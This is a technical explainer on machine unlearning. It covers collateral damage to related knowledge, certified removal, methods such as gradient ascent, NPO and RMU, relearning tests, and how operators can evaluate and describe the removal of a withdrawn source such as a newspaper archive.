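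This is good evidence that a model's structure affects collateral damage, since all six models saw the same articles and went through the same unlearning procedures. It is weaker evidence that entanglement in particular is responsible. Selective gradient masking also concentrates biology in known weights, so localization changed along with entanglement, and other properties may have changed too. Each level of masking had only one trained model. Some of the measured damage may also be a correct result of removing biology, because a model that had never read any biology would probably be worse at medicine.

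Tang and Khanna instead started with a finished model and trained it for five passes through the data to give each forget example an embedding close to that of its paraphrase and far from those of retained examples. They then ran an ordinary unlearning method for ten passes. On a benchmark of invented authors, this scored 0.771 on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness, compared with 0.734 for fifteen passes of the ordinary method alone. With another unlearning method, the scores were 0.704 and 0.654. Although the first stage had no explicit forgetting objective, it reduced a measure of how easily the text to be forgotten could be extracted, from 0.89 to 0.43. Part of the advantage may therefore come from forgetting during the first stage rather than from easier forgetting afterwards.

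### Forecasting damage from the text

An operator with a finished model can't change how it was trained, but may be able to predict which removals will badly damage its other knowledge. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They removed each of the 100 sets separately from two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using three algorithms: plain gradient ascent, NPO (a gentler variant) and UNDIAL, which trains the model towards adjusted versions of its own predictions.

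They measured damage by dividing a text's perplexity after unlearning by its perplexity before. To compare removals of different strengths, they defined a collateral damage ratio for a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$:

$$\rho_{f,e}=\frac{\log\left(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

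The logarithm of perplexity is the average loss per token, so $\rho$ is the rise in loss on the evaluation text divided by the rise on the forget set. It is 0 if loss on the evaluation text doesn't change and 1 if it rises as much as loss on the forget set. For Llama under gradient ascent, average perplexity rose by a factor of 5.20 on the forget set and 3.80 on other text about the same subject. The ratio for these averages is $\ln 3.80/\ln 5.20=1.34/1.65=0.81$.

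| Text | Perplexity, after ÷ before | Collateral damage ratio | Fall in question-answering accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 | 1 | 9.3 points |
| Same subject | 3.80 | 0.81 | 3.6 points |
| Other subjects | 2.42 | 0.54 | 2.9 points |

Perplexity seems to exaggerate the loss of knowledge here. It more than doubled on unrelated subjects, but the model still answered almost as many multiple-choice questions about them correctly as before. The removal also worked poorly, lowering accuracy on the forget set only from 61.4% to 52.1%.

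The damage shrank with distance for every combination of model and algorithm, but its size depended heavily on the algorithm. On Qwen, gradient ascent multiplied the forget set's perplexity by 12.85, while NPO and UNDIAL raised it by only 5% to 65% across the two models. $\rho$ can be misleading when the changes are this small. For example, if perplexity rises by 5% on the forget set and 3% elsewhere, $\rho$ is about 0.6, although the model has hardly changed.

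Su and colleagues then trained predictors to estimate $\rho$ before any unlearning. The predictors used 80 features of the two sets of text, such as length, variety of words and the distance between the sets' centres, as measured by a small, separate embedding model. This distance was the strongest single feature, and damage was greater when the sets were closer. Damage was also greater when the most similar passages within the forget set were very alike. Features of the evaluation text alone mattered less.

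For the main test, Su and colleagues held back one of the ten subjects and trained predictors on the other nine. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in $\rho$ that the predictions explained, where 1 is perfect. They tried three types of predictor, and the type that did best on the held-back subject varied from case to case. An operator has to choose a type in advance, so the right-hand column uses whichever did best in cross-validation on the other nine subjects.

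| Algorithm and model | Best predictor in hindsight | Predictor chosen in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, Llama | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gradient ascent, Qwen | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| NPO, Llama | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| NPO, Qwen | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| UNDIAL, Llama | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| UNDIAL, Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 |

A predictor that explains half of the variation on an unfamiliar subject is good enough for deciding which removals to examine first, but not for approving one. It's less clear how well the predictors rank removals, because Su and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL in one analysis and 0.59 for UNDIAL on Llama in another, though they describe the tests as the same kind. In the second analysis, the distance between centres alone did as well as all 80 features for UNDIAL, but clearly worse for the other two algorithms.

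These features describe the text, not the model, so a single predictor based on them would forecast the same damage for all six of Wybitul and colleagues' models, although the actual damage differed by up to a factor of four. The predictor also has to be trained on past removals, and Su and colleagues ran 100 for each combination of model and algorithm. This makes sense for an operator who expects many requests, but not for one with a single request.

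Ordinary models may differ less than those six. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested models from which other researchers had tried to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons. It used 352,961 questions, written from Wikipedia, at graded distances from the removed topics. All eight unlearning methods did the most harm near the target, but the pattern of harm at greater distances differed by method. With some methods, the model's performance recovered smoothly with distance, while with others it stayed well below the original model's at every distance. Rinberg and colleagues also tried two of the methods on other families of models, and each method produced nearly the same pattern across families. This suggests that an operator can learn something about the damage to expect from how a method behaved on a similar model.

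Performance on the closest topics also fell much less than performance on the removed questions. Rinberg and colleagues suspect that the methods suppress particular wordings and leave the underlying knowledge in place. Low collateral damage is therefore a sign of precise removal only if the knowledge was actually removed.

### Does knowing the location help?

If an operator knew which weights held a source's knowledge, they could change those and freeze the rest. Several unlearning methods try to find these weights and change only them. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on value vectors, groups of weights in the layers where many researchers think language models store facts. Each method picked the 10% of value vectors that seemed most relevant to the forget set, and an unlearning algorithm changed only those. A random 10%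 scored slightly higher than the best of the three methods on the trade-off between forgetting and retention with a Llama model (0.529 to 0.525), and clearly higher with an OLMo model (0.582 to 0.542).

The methods might have picked the wrong weights, so Lee and colleagues created a case where they knew the right ones. They trained a model on the retain set, then taught it the forget set while allowing only a chosen 10% of value vectors to change. They then unlearned the forget set by changing either those value vectors or a different random 10%. Across two models, four unlearning methods and five repetitions, changing the vectors that had learned the forget set gave no significant advantage. The average trade-off scores differed by at most 0.007, and the random vectors sometimes did better. Many different changes to a network can produce nearly the same behaviour, which may be why the original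 location mattered so little.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) came to a more favourable view of localization. They trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters to memorize personal details of invented people, and confined each group's details to its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set and three the retain set. They then checked whether existing unlearning methods mainly changed the weights that held the forget set. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.515 for e-mail addresses in the smaller model.

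A simple method that was given the true location scored 0.915. It removed the addresses, preserved the facts it was meant to keep and reduced general ability only slightly. Its effect was also the hardest to reverse. After further training on other people's details, its model leaked the fewest removed addresses, although the best ordinary method did equally well for phone and driver's licence numbers.

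Entanglement may explain the disagreement. In LACUNA, details about the forgotten and retained people were in different weights, so confining changes to the first set of weights automatically protected the second. Lee and colleagues had trained the retain set into all the weights, including those that later received the forget set, so confining changes to the forget set's true location did not automatically protect the retain set. They also ran a control that LACUNA lacks, restricting the same method to an equally large set of random weights. Without that control, some of the benefit in LACUNA could come from changing fewer weights, regardless of which ones.

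In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) separated finding where a fact is stored from choosing where to intervene. Their score for locating stored facts was almost perfect, at 0.981 on the same scale as LACUNA's. Yet the storage location was the better place to intervene for only 17 of 36 facts, no better than chance. Training a small set of added weights worked better for 35 of the 36. They therefore rank groups of weights by how the planned update would affect forgotten and retained data, using gradient products like the one above. This beat location-based methods in most comparisons, though several margins were close to zero.

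Some evidence suggests that a better choice of where to edit can help. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) found stark differences depending on which components they edited. They favour editing the layers where a model looks up a fact over those that carry the answer to the output, because a fact that survives in the earlier layers may still be extracted another way. This supports localization more as a way to make removal last than as a way to protect other knowledge, which requires an operator to know what else depends on the same weights.

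### Deciding whether a removal is risky

These findings suggest a procedure that an operator can follow before changing the deployed model. Suppose a local newspaper has withdrawn its archive.

1. Check that the model learned from the data. If the training records show that some of the articles never went into training, leave those out of the update. They have no influence to remove, and unlearning them can cause a lot of damage.
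2. Prepare tests at several distances. These could cover the newspaper's own stories, other sources' reports on the same town, a neighbouring town, and unrelated subjects. Like Rinberg and colleagues, the operator can retrieve encyclopedia articles in order of similarity and have a language model write questions from them. Some harmless questions should also mention a removed topic in passing. *RA²* (2026) found that unlearned models could keep their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and still fail ordinary tasks once the prompt came close to the removed subject.
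3. Measure entanglement in the model itself. Calculate the variance entanglement score, the sliced distance and the gradient product between the archive and each group of test material, and compare them with the figures from earlier removals in the same model.
4. Try the removal on a copy. Run at least two unlearning methods until the loss on the archive has risen by a fixed amount, and record both the rise in loss and the collateral damage ratio for each group.
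5. Estimate what the retrained reference would lose. If retraining is too expensive, training a much smaller model with and without the archive gives a rough idea.

Suppose that in the trial, the loss rises by 0.40 on the archive, 0.30 on the neighbouring town and 0.02 on unrelated subjects. The collateral damage ratios are then 0.75 for the neighbouring town and 0.05 for unrelated subjects. If the small model trained without the archive is only 0.05 worse on the neighbouring town, most of the 0.30 is collateral damage. This would barely show in an average over all the retained data, because the neighbouring town makes up so little of it.

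The operator could then repeat the trial with more text about the neighbouring town in the retained data used during unlearning. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained examples closest to the forget set in the model's representations are damaged most, and it recommends this kind of weighting. If every method still causes heavy damage, retraining may be the only adequate option, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge for some requests.

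No published threshold separates a safe removal from a risky one. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most unlearning experiments have used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. For a larger model, a trial removal on a copy of the model deserves more weight than any forecast.

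## Removing a source from a finished model

Retraining without the forget set gives the strongest guarantee because it produces the retrained reference. The operator needs only accurate records of where the source's data went. Training can restart from a checkpoint saved before the model was trained on any of that data, but if the developer shuffled the source's documents in with everything else, that checkpoint will be near the start of training. The operator must also rebuild every model fine-tuned from the old one. Unless the developer planned for removals before training, each request means repeating almost all of the work.

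An operator who can't afford to retrain the model without the source can correct the existing weights instead. For some simple models, the corrected model is provably almost indistinguishable from a retrained one. For large neural networks, operators mostly use fine-tuning methods that have no such proof.

### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave the name certified removal to unlearning that provably meets the formal definition with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. In symbols, with $A$ as the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $x$ the example to remove and $M$ the removal procedure, the definition requires that, for every set $T$ of possible models,

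$$P\big(M(A(D),D,x)\in T\big)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(A(D\setminus x)\in T\big)+\delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. If $\varepsilon$ is 1, for example, no outcome is more than about 2.7 times as likely under one procedure as under the other, apart from the small allowance $\delta$.

The correction is a single Newton step:

$$w^-=\hat w+H_{-x}^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_x(\hat w)$$

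Here $\hat w$ is the vector of trained weights, $\ell_x$ is the removed example's loss (including its share of any penalty on large weights), and $H_{-x}$ is the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. This is the influence-function estimate, except that the curvature leaves out the removed example. In least squares, as with the line through three points, the curvature doesn't depend on the weights, so one step always reaches the retrained solution and $\varepsilon$ is zero.

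In logistic regression, the curvature changes as the weights move, so the step lands slightly off the minimum for the remaining examples. At that minimum, their gradients would cancel out, but after the step a small gradient $u$ is left over. Even a tiny error can reveal that the removed example was in the training data. Guo and colleagues describe a regression in which each feature occurs in only one example. Without that example, the feature's weight would be exactly zero, so any other value shows that the model was trained on it.

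Adding a random term $b\cdot w$ to the loss before training hides the leftover gradient $u$. The corrected model is then exactly the model that retraining would have produced if the random term had used $b-u$ instead of $b$. When the noise is much larger than $u$, both values are about equally likely, so an observer can't tell whether the model was corrected or retrained. Each removal adds to the possible error, and once the total exceeds what the noise can hide, the operator has to retrain.

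Guo and colleagues tested this on a million photographs of scenes. They extracted features from each photograph with a network trained on public images, and used the data that might need to be removed only to train linear classifiers on those features. Supporting more than 10,000 removals at $\varepsilon=1$ lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 83.3%. Each removal took about half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining the classifiers.

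Unusual examples are harder to remove. In a test on handwritten digits, oddly shaped digits required much larger corrections than typical ones. Removing many examples at once also weakens the guarantee, because the worst-case error grows roughly with the square of the number removed. Removing 100 articles in one step makes the error bound about 10,000 times larger than removing one. If the articles are removed one at a time and the curvature is recalculated each time, the bound is only about 100 times larger.

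### Which models the proof covers

The proof requires a linear model, a convex loss and a penalty on large weights. It can apply to the last layer of a neural network if the other layers were not trained on the source. If they were, the developer must have trained them with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the result.

Later work has made certified removal more accurate without extending it far. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studied models with about as many weights as examples. If both numbers grow a hundredfold, the error shrinks by a factor of 10 after one Newton step and by a factor of 1,000 after two. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adjusts the amount of noise to the example being removed, but when training itself is noisy, its full proof covers only ridge regression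 (least squares with a penalty on large weights). *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) allows the retrained model to be far from the original, but its working example is still a linear model with a penalty.

*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an earlier proposal for neural networks, which is to add a constant to the curvature, as practitioners do with influence functions. Other methods, which *SoK* (2026) surveys, add noise while fine-tuning the model on the remaining data, and some of them have proofs for non-convex losses.

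Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, tested whether such guarantees hold in practice. In each run, they included a random half of some candidate images in the training data, unlearned that half, and tried to work out from the finished model which images they had included. Guessing better than chance gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$. A Newton-type method whose proof assumes a convex loss had a bound of 142.5 on an image classifier, whose loss is not convex. Since $e^{142.5}$ is about $10^{62}$, the method guarantees practically nothing there. Gradient ascent and plain fine-tuning on the retained images both had bounds of about 80. On a small model of Shakespeare's text, gradient ascent had a bound of only 0.17, so the bound for one method can differ greatly on different data.

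Two methods with proofs for non-convex losses passed the audit. The bound for one was near zero even when its certificate allowed an $\varepsilon$ of 100,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee by itself. The proof for the other covers only training that uses the whole dataset at every step, and nobody trains large language models that way. Passing an audit doesn't prove that the source is gone, because an audit can only disprove a guarantee.

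### Three objectives without a proof

Approximate unlearning fine-tunes the model on an objective that should make it lose the forget set and keep the rest. The simplest is gradient ascent with a retain term. If $L_F$ and $L_R$ are the average losses on the forget and retain sets, it minimises $-L_F(w)+\alpha L_R(w)$, so each step is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\eta\,\nabla L_F(w_t)-\eta\alpha\,\nabla L_R(w_t)$$

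The forget-set gradient pushes the weights towards higher loss on the source, while the retain-set gradient pulls them towards values that suit the other data. The loss on the forget set has no upper limit, so the objective has no built-in stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues showed in *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) that the forget-set gradient stays about the same size even when the model already gives the forgotten answer almost no probability. The weights keep moving at a steady rate until the model produces gibberish.

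One test of gradient ascent used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. After six steps of gradient ascent to remove two of the authors, the model was closest to a reference model retrained without them. Further steps made it much worse. An operator would have to stop at the right step, which varies unpredictably from case to case.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises

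$$L_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb E_F\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_w(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $p_w(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the forgotten answer $y$, $p_0(y\mid x)$ is the original model's probability, and $\beta$ is a setting. The gradient for each example is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by

$$\frac{2p_w^{\beta}}{p_w^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta}}$$

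This factor starts at 1. With $\beta=1$, it falls to 0.18 when the answer is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The weights therefore change more slowly as the model stops giving the answer. In a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance the weights move grows with the logarithm of the number of steps rather than in proportion to it.

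NPO with an added retain term was the only method compared that could make a model forget 20 authors while keeping it useful and passing a statistical comparison with the retrained reference model. Passing meant the test found no significant difference between the two models in a measure of their answers, which doesn't show that the models are alike.

RMU works on internal activations instead of answers. If $h_w(x)$ is the activation at one chosen layer, it minimises

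$$\mathbb E_F\lVert h_w(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb E_R\lVert h_w(x)-h_{w_0}(x)\rVert^2$$

where $u$ is a random direction, $c$ sets how far to push, and $w_0$ is the original weights. The first term moves activations on forget text towards a meaningless target, and the second holds activations on retained text where they were. The method comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which tests for knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. It changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, and leaves all the other weights alone.

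The first version of RMU used a different target, pushing activations in the direction that separates a prompt calling the model a novice from one calling it an expert. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features of an activation alike, including those also used by the knowledge that should be kept.

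### Why the damage falls on neighbours

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) derives where collateral damage falls and names the effect localized collateral forgetting. Its simplest case is linear regression with one deleted point, whose features are $x_f$. The trained model's error on that point, its prediction minus the true value, is $e_f$.

1. The gradient of the squared error is $2e_fx_f$, so a step of gradient ascent adds $2\eta e_fx_f$ to the weights. They move only along $x_f$.
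2. The error on the deleted point is then $1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$ times as large, which makes the next step bigger.
3. The same step shifts the prediction for a retained point $x_q$ by $2\eta e_f\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$. The inner product $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$ measures how far the two points share a direction.
4. After $T$ steps, the shifts add up to $K\langle x_q,x_f\rangle e_f$, where $K=\big((1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T-1\big)/\lVert x_f\rVert^2$ and $e_f$ is the error at the start.

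To get the expected damage, we square the shift and average over the noise in the data, which has variance $\sigma^2$. With many training points, the original errors on the two points are almost unrelated, so the cross term nearly vanishes. Retraining without one point also barely changes the other predictions. The excess squared error compared with the retrained reference is therefore approximately

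$$K^2\sigma^2\,\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2$$

If all feature vectors have length 1, the inner product of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. A retained point with a cosine of 0.9 to the deleted point has $0.81/0.09=9$ times as much excess error as one with a cosine of 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.05 and ten steps, $K$ is 1.59, so the excess errors are about $2.06\sigma^2$ and $0.23\sigma^2$. A point at right angles to the deleted one has no excess error, and a point with a cosine of −0.9 has as much as one with a cosine of 0.9.

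Random labelling, another common method, trains the model on the forget examples with labels chosen by coin toss. Dolgova and Stich analysed it in logistic regression with at least as many weights as examples. The updates again move the weights only along the forget examples' features. Ignoring any penalty on large weights, the retained point's logit (the score that the model converts into a probability) changes by

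$$\alpha_q^\top\big(z^F_T-z^F_0\big)$$

where $z^F_0$ and $z^F_T$ are the logits of the forget examples before and after unlearning, and $\alpha_q$ describes how much of $x_q$ can be built from the forget examples. With one deleted point and features of length 1, $\alpha_q$ is just the cosine.

Suppose training on random labels lowers the deleted point's logit from 4 to 0, a probability of 50%. A retained point whose cosine similarity to the deleted point is 0.9 then has its logit lowered by 3.6. If its logit was 3, the probability of its correct label falls from 95% to 35%. At a cosine similarity of 0.3, it would fall only to 86%.

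### Why fine-tuning on retained data is not enough

The obvious repair is to train on the retained examples while removing the source. Dolgova and Stich proved that, in their logistic model, this can restore the predictions of a reference model retrained without the source on every retained example, but predictions on new examples nearby can still be wrong.

We can see this in a model with two features. The only retained example is $r=(1,0)$, with a logit of 3, and the deleted example is $f=(0.6,0.8)$. Retraining on $r$ alone gives the weights (3, 0), if we take the smallest weights that fit. The retrained model gives $f$ a logit of 1.8 because $f$ resembles $r$. Unlearning with random labels and fine-tuning requires a logit of 3 on $r$ and 0 on $f$, which gives the weights (3, −2.25).

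| Example | Features | Retrained model | Random labels and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Deleted | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 | 0 |
| New, halfway between | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The retained example is fully repaired, but the new one has lost 0.9, because half of that example lies along $f$, where the random labels gave 0 instead of 1.8. More training on $r$ can't help, because the model already fits $r$ perfectly. An operator who checked only the retained training examples would find no damage.

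These derivations treat the features as fixed, but unlearning also changes a neural network's features. Dolgova and Stich still found the same pattern in image classifiers. When they removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, the digits most similar to 9 in the model's representations lost the most accuracy relative to retraining.

### Better targets from a small local model

In the two-feature example, training $f$ towards 1.8 instead of 0 would have made the two models agree everywhere. So the best target for a forgotten example is the retrained reference's prediction, which the operator doesn't have. Dolgova and Stich's remedy, Local Teacher Distillation, estimates that prediction with a small model trained only on retained examples near the forget set.

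The operator first averages the forget examples' representations and finds the retained examples closest to that average. The operator then trains a small network, the teacher, on these neighbours and their true labels. The teacher, which has never seen the forget examples, gives each one a soft label, meaning probabilities spread over several classes. Finally, the operator fine-tunes the original model on the retained data with true labels and on the forget examples with the teacher's soft labels.

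The main test was to remove the influence of half the couch training images from a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The teacher used 1,000 neighbouring images. The table gives the average percentage accuracy over five runs. "Influence unlearning" is a removal method based on influence functions.

| Method | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches | All new images |
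|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 72.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 69.6 |
| Random labels | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 67.9 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 71.5 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 70.8 |

Gradient ascent harmed performance on the couch images it should have kept as much as on those it should have removed. On all new images, influence unlearning came within a point of the retrained model, but on new couch images it was almost 18 points too low. Local Teacher Distillation differed from the retrained model by an average of 4.9 points across the three couch measures, compared with 12.4 for the next-best method. Local Teacher Distillation took 227 seconds, while retraining took 1,559.

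The remedy is incomplete. Accuracy on new couches was still 6.6 points too low, and random labels came closer on that measure. The result also depends heavily on the choice of neighbours. When the teacher was trained on random retained images, accuracy on the deleted couches fell to 20.0%, far below the reference. Couches are also an easy forget set because they resemble each other. A newspaper's archive covers many subjects, so it would probably need several groups of neighbours and perhaps several teachers. Dolgova and Stich suggest this for mixed forget sets, but they tested only image classifiers.

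### Protecting adjacent data separately

*Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the retain set into adjacent data, which are closely related to the forget set, and remote data. Its method raises the loss on the forget set while holding the loss on remote data at its original level, using a penalty whose strength adjusts automatically. The method leaves out the adjacent data at this stage because their gradients conflict with forgetting, so the model gets worse on the adjacent data.

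The method then repairs the model's performance on the adjacent data. It takes the gradient that would improve this performance and subtracts the components along the gradients of the forget and remote losses. To first order, a step in the remaining direction improves performance on the adjacent data without changing the other two losses.

Holding the average forget loss steady was not enough. If two forgotten examples each have a loss of 5, the repair could change the losses to 0.1 and 9.9, which keeps the average the same but means the model now gets one example right. Cheng and colleagues therefore also penalise changes in the distribution of losses, which they measure by sorting and pairing the losses, as in the sliced distance. Without this penalty, accuracy on the forgotten training images rose from 0 to about 19%.

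In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the model sorted images into 20 broad categories, and the task was to remove the influence of one of the five types of fish. The table shows percentage accuracy on new images. DELETE is an existing method for removing whole classes.

| Method | Aquarium fish (forget) | Other fish (adjacent) | Everything else (remote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
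| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| DELETE | 0.7 | 2.8 | 82.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 2.3 | 78.2 | 81.1 |

The method protected adjacent data well, especially compared with DELETE, which made the model fail on nearly all fish. In a harder test on photographs of faces, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 25.5% on the forget group, but also from 89.9% to 75.1% on the adjacent group.

Cheng and colleagues aim for low accuracy on the forget set rather than agreement with the retrained reference. A model retrained without aquarium fish would probably still recognise many of them as fish, just as the retrained model above recognised 47% of the deleted couches. For a contributor who wants only the influence of its data removed, 2.3% accuracy is probably too low.

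The aim makes more sense when the labels were wrong. In another experiment, the training data labeled toxic sentences about LGBTQ people as normal. Unlearning lowered the share of new toxic sentences that the model misclassified as normal from 78.1% to 14.3%. It also made the model flag more harmless sentences about the same people as toxic, reducing accuracy on those sentences from 95.5% to 85.9%.

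### Hidden or removed

Approximate methods can stop a model from giving an answer without removing the information from its weights. NPO's gradient shrinks once the answer becomes unlikely, even if the model still contains the information. RMU leaves most layers unchanged, so the later layers may still be able to use the knowledge if someone restores the activations.

Researchers test for this with relearning, in which they briefly fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the forgotten data and measure how much it recovers. Any model can learn from new training data, so the right comparison is with the retrained reference after the same fine-tuning.

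*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made that comparison on TOFU. Models unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO or training on "I don't know" answers quickly regained the forgotten material when fine-tuned on it, while the retrained model resisted relearning best. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), brief relearning restored 27 percentage points of accuracy on dangerous knowledge after RMU, and 30 points after a variant of it. Some other unlearned models recovered little, but only because unlearning had severely damaged their general behaviour, so resistance to relearning is a good sign only if the model still works.

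Newer methods have reduced the problem. *Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) fine-tuned unlearned models on a random tenth of the forget set, then measured how readily they completed the forgotten answers when given a short opening. With ordinary updates, the scores of models unlearned with RMU rose sharply. Models unlearned with NPO had the lowest final scores, and with the paper's new update rule, which treats each weight matrix as a whole, they stayed close to the retrained reference throughout. However, *BLADE* (August 2026) found that its own method and a strong rival both did worse after a single pass through the forget set.

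*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes the quick recovery to how existing methods change a model's representations. They mainly change them along the dominant components, the directions in which the representations vary most, and relearning easily reverses those changes. Changes along the minor components are harder to reverse, and much less knowledge returned after relearning when a method targeted those components.

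Hidden knowledge can also be detected without making the model relearn it. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a secret out of a model's answers, but a probe (a simple classifier that reads internal activations) still detected it perfectly. The secret returned after one to three training steps, depending on which weights had been edited.

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, compared a model's activations on questions about a subject with its activations on the same questions without the identifying names. The differences pointed in similar directions for subjects the model had learned and were scattered for subjects it hadn't. After unlearning, the more scattered a model's differences were, the harder it was to recover the subject by prompting with examples (a correlation of about −0.5). For other attacks, the relationship could be reversed, so this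 measure isn't enough on its own to certify a removal.

### What an operator can promise

The newspaper that withdrew its archive might ask the operator for a written assurance. After full retraining, the operator can state that no article from the archive was used to train the new weights, if the records are complete. The model's output may still include facts that other sources also reported. After certified removal, the operator can state $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and which part of the model the proof covers. An assurance that covers only the last layer is of little use if the newspaper's articles were also used to train the layers below.

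After approximate unlearning, the operator can honestly claim only what its tests support, and they don't show that the data has been deleted from the model. It might report that the model no longer reproduced the articles when prompted in certain ways, and that brief relearning brought back no more of them than it produced in a comparable model trained without them.

The risk depends on who can train the model. If outsiders can only send it prompts, they can't use relearning, but they can still try clever prompts. Once the operator publishes the weights, anyone with a few of the articles can try to recover the others. The operator's own updates can also bring material back, as happened in the LACUNA experiments. An operator that gives an assurance based on tests should therefore state which version of the model it tested, and repeat the tests after every update.

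## Checking what was removed and what was harmed

After unlearning, an operator wants to know whether the source's influence is gone and whether the model lost anything else. A single score on the removed data can't show both, because a model that has lost everything also does badly on that data.

### Four groups of questions

The operator can sort the test questions by where the model could have learned the answers. For the local newspaper that withdrew its archive, the groups might be:

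| Group | Example | Expected result if removal worked |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only the removed source supplied | How a councillor voted at a meeting nobody else reported | Falls to the level of a guess |
| Facts it shared with other sources | The date of a flood that a news agency also reported | Stays, perhaps slightly weaker |
| Adjacent material | The neighbouring town's council, covered by another newspaper | Falls only as far as retraining would make it fall |
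| Distant abilities | Arithmetic, translation | Stays the same |

The exact figures come from the retrained reference. Even in the first group, the expected score is rarely zero. For example, if a councillor could only vote yes or no, a model that has no information about the meeting will still be right about half the time.

To sort the questions, the operator has to search the retain set carefully for other reports of each fact, including those worded differently. If the search misses the agency's story about the flood, a correct removal will look like a failed one.

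Each fact should also be tested in several wordings, including some that the unlearning procedure never used. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught small language models invented facts, unlearned some of them, and compared the results with models retrained without those facts. Some unlearned models closely matched the retrained one on the wordings used in training. On new wordings, however, their loss on the supposedly forgotten facts was on average 2.82 lower than the retrained model's. By comparison, retraining the reference model again changed the loss on a fact by less than 0.93 in about nine cases out of ten.

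### Why a low score can be a bad sign

Many researchers treat falling accuracy on the forget set as progress. Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues (September 2026), in *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?*, proved that this is the wrong goal when the forget set is a random sample of the training data. If $\hat w_R$ is the model trained on the retained examples and $P$ is the population that all the examples came from, then

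$$\mathbb E\big[L_F(\hat w_R)\big]=\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(\hat w_R;z)\big]$$

The left side is the expected loss on the deleted examples, and the right side is the expected loss on new ones. The two are equal because the retrained model depends only on the retained examples. Since the deleted examples were chosen at random, they are still independent draws from the population, just like new ones. The equality also holds for accuracy.

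Wu and colleagues tested this by removing the influence of 5,000 randomly chosen training images from a ten-class image classifier. SalUn, an existing method, mainly changes the weights most relevant to the data being removed.

| Method | Deleted images | Retained images | New images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 94.75% | 100.00% | 94.35% |
| Fine-tuning on retained images | 99.74% | 99.84% | 93.82% |
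| SalUn | 99.10% | 99.93% | 94.16% |
| Gradient ascent | 20.02% | 20.35% | 20.39% |

Ranking the methods by lowest accuracy on the deleted images would put gradient ascent first, even though it had ruined the whole classifier. Fine-tuning and SalUn had a much smaller error in the opposite direction, with their models still more accurate on the deleted images than a model trained without them.

A withdrawn source is not a random sample, so a retrained model will often do worse on that source's documents than on ordinary new text. In the earlier couch experiment, the retrained model did far worse on the deleted couches than on new images in general, but only slightly worse than on new couches. When retraining is too expensive, unseen material of the same kind can give a rough idea of the right score. The newspaper, for example, might have articles that never went into training, though these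 could cover harder subjects than the archive did.

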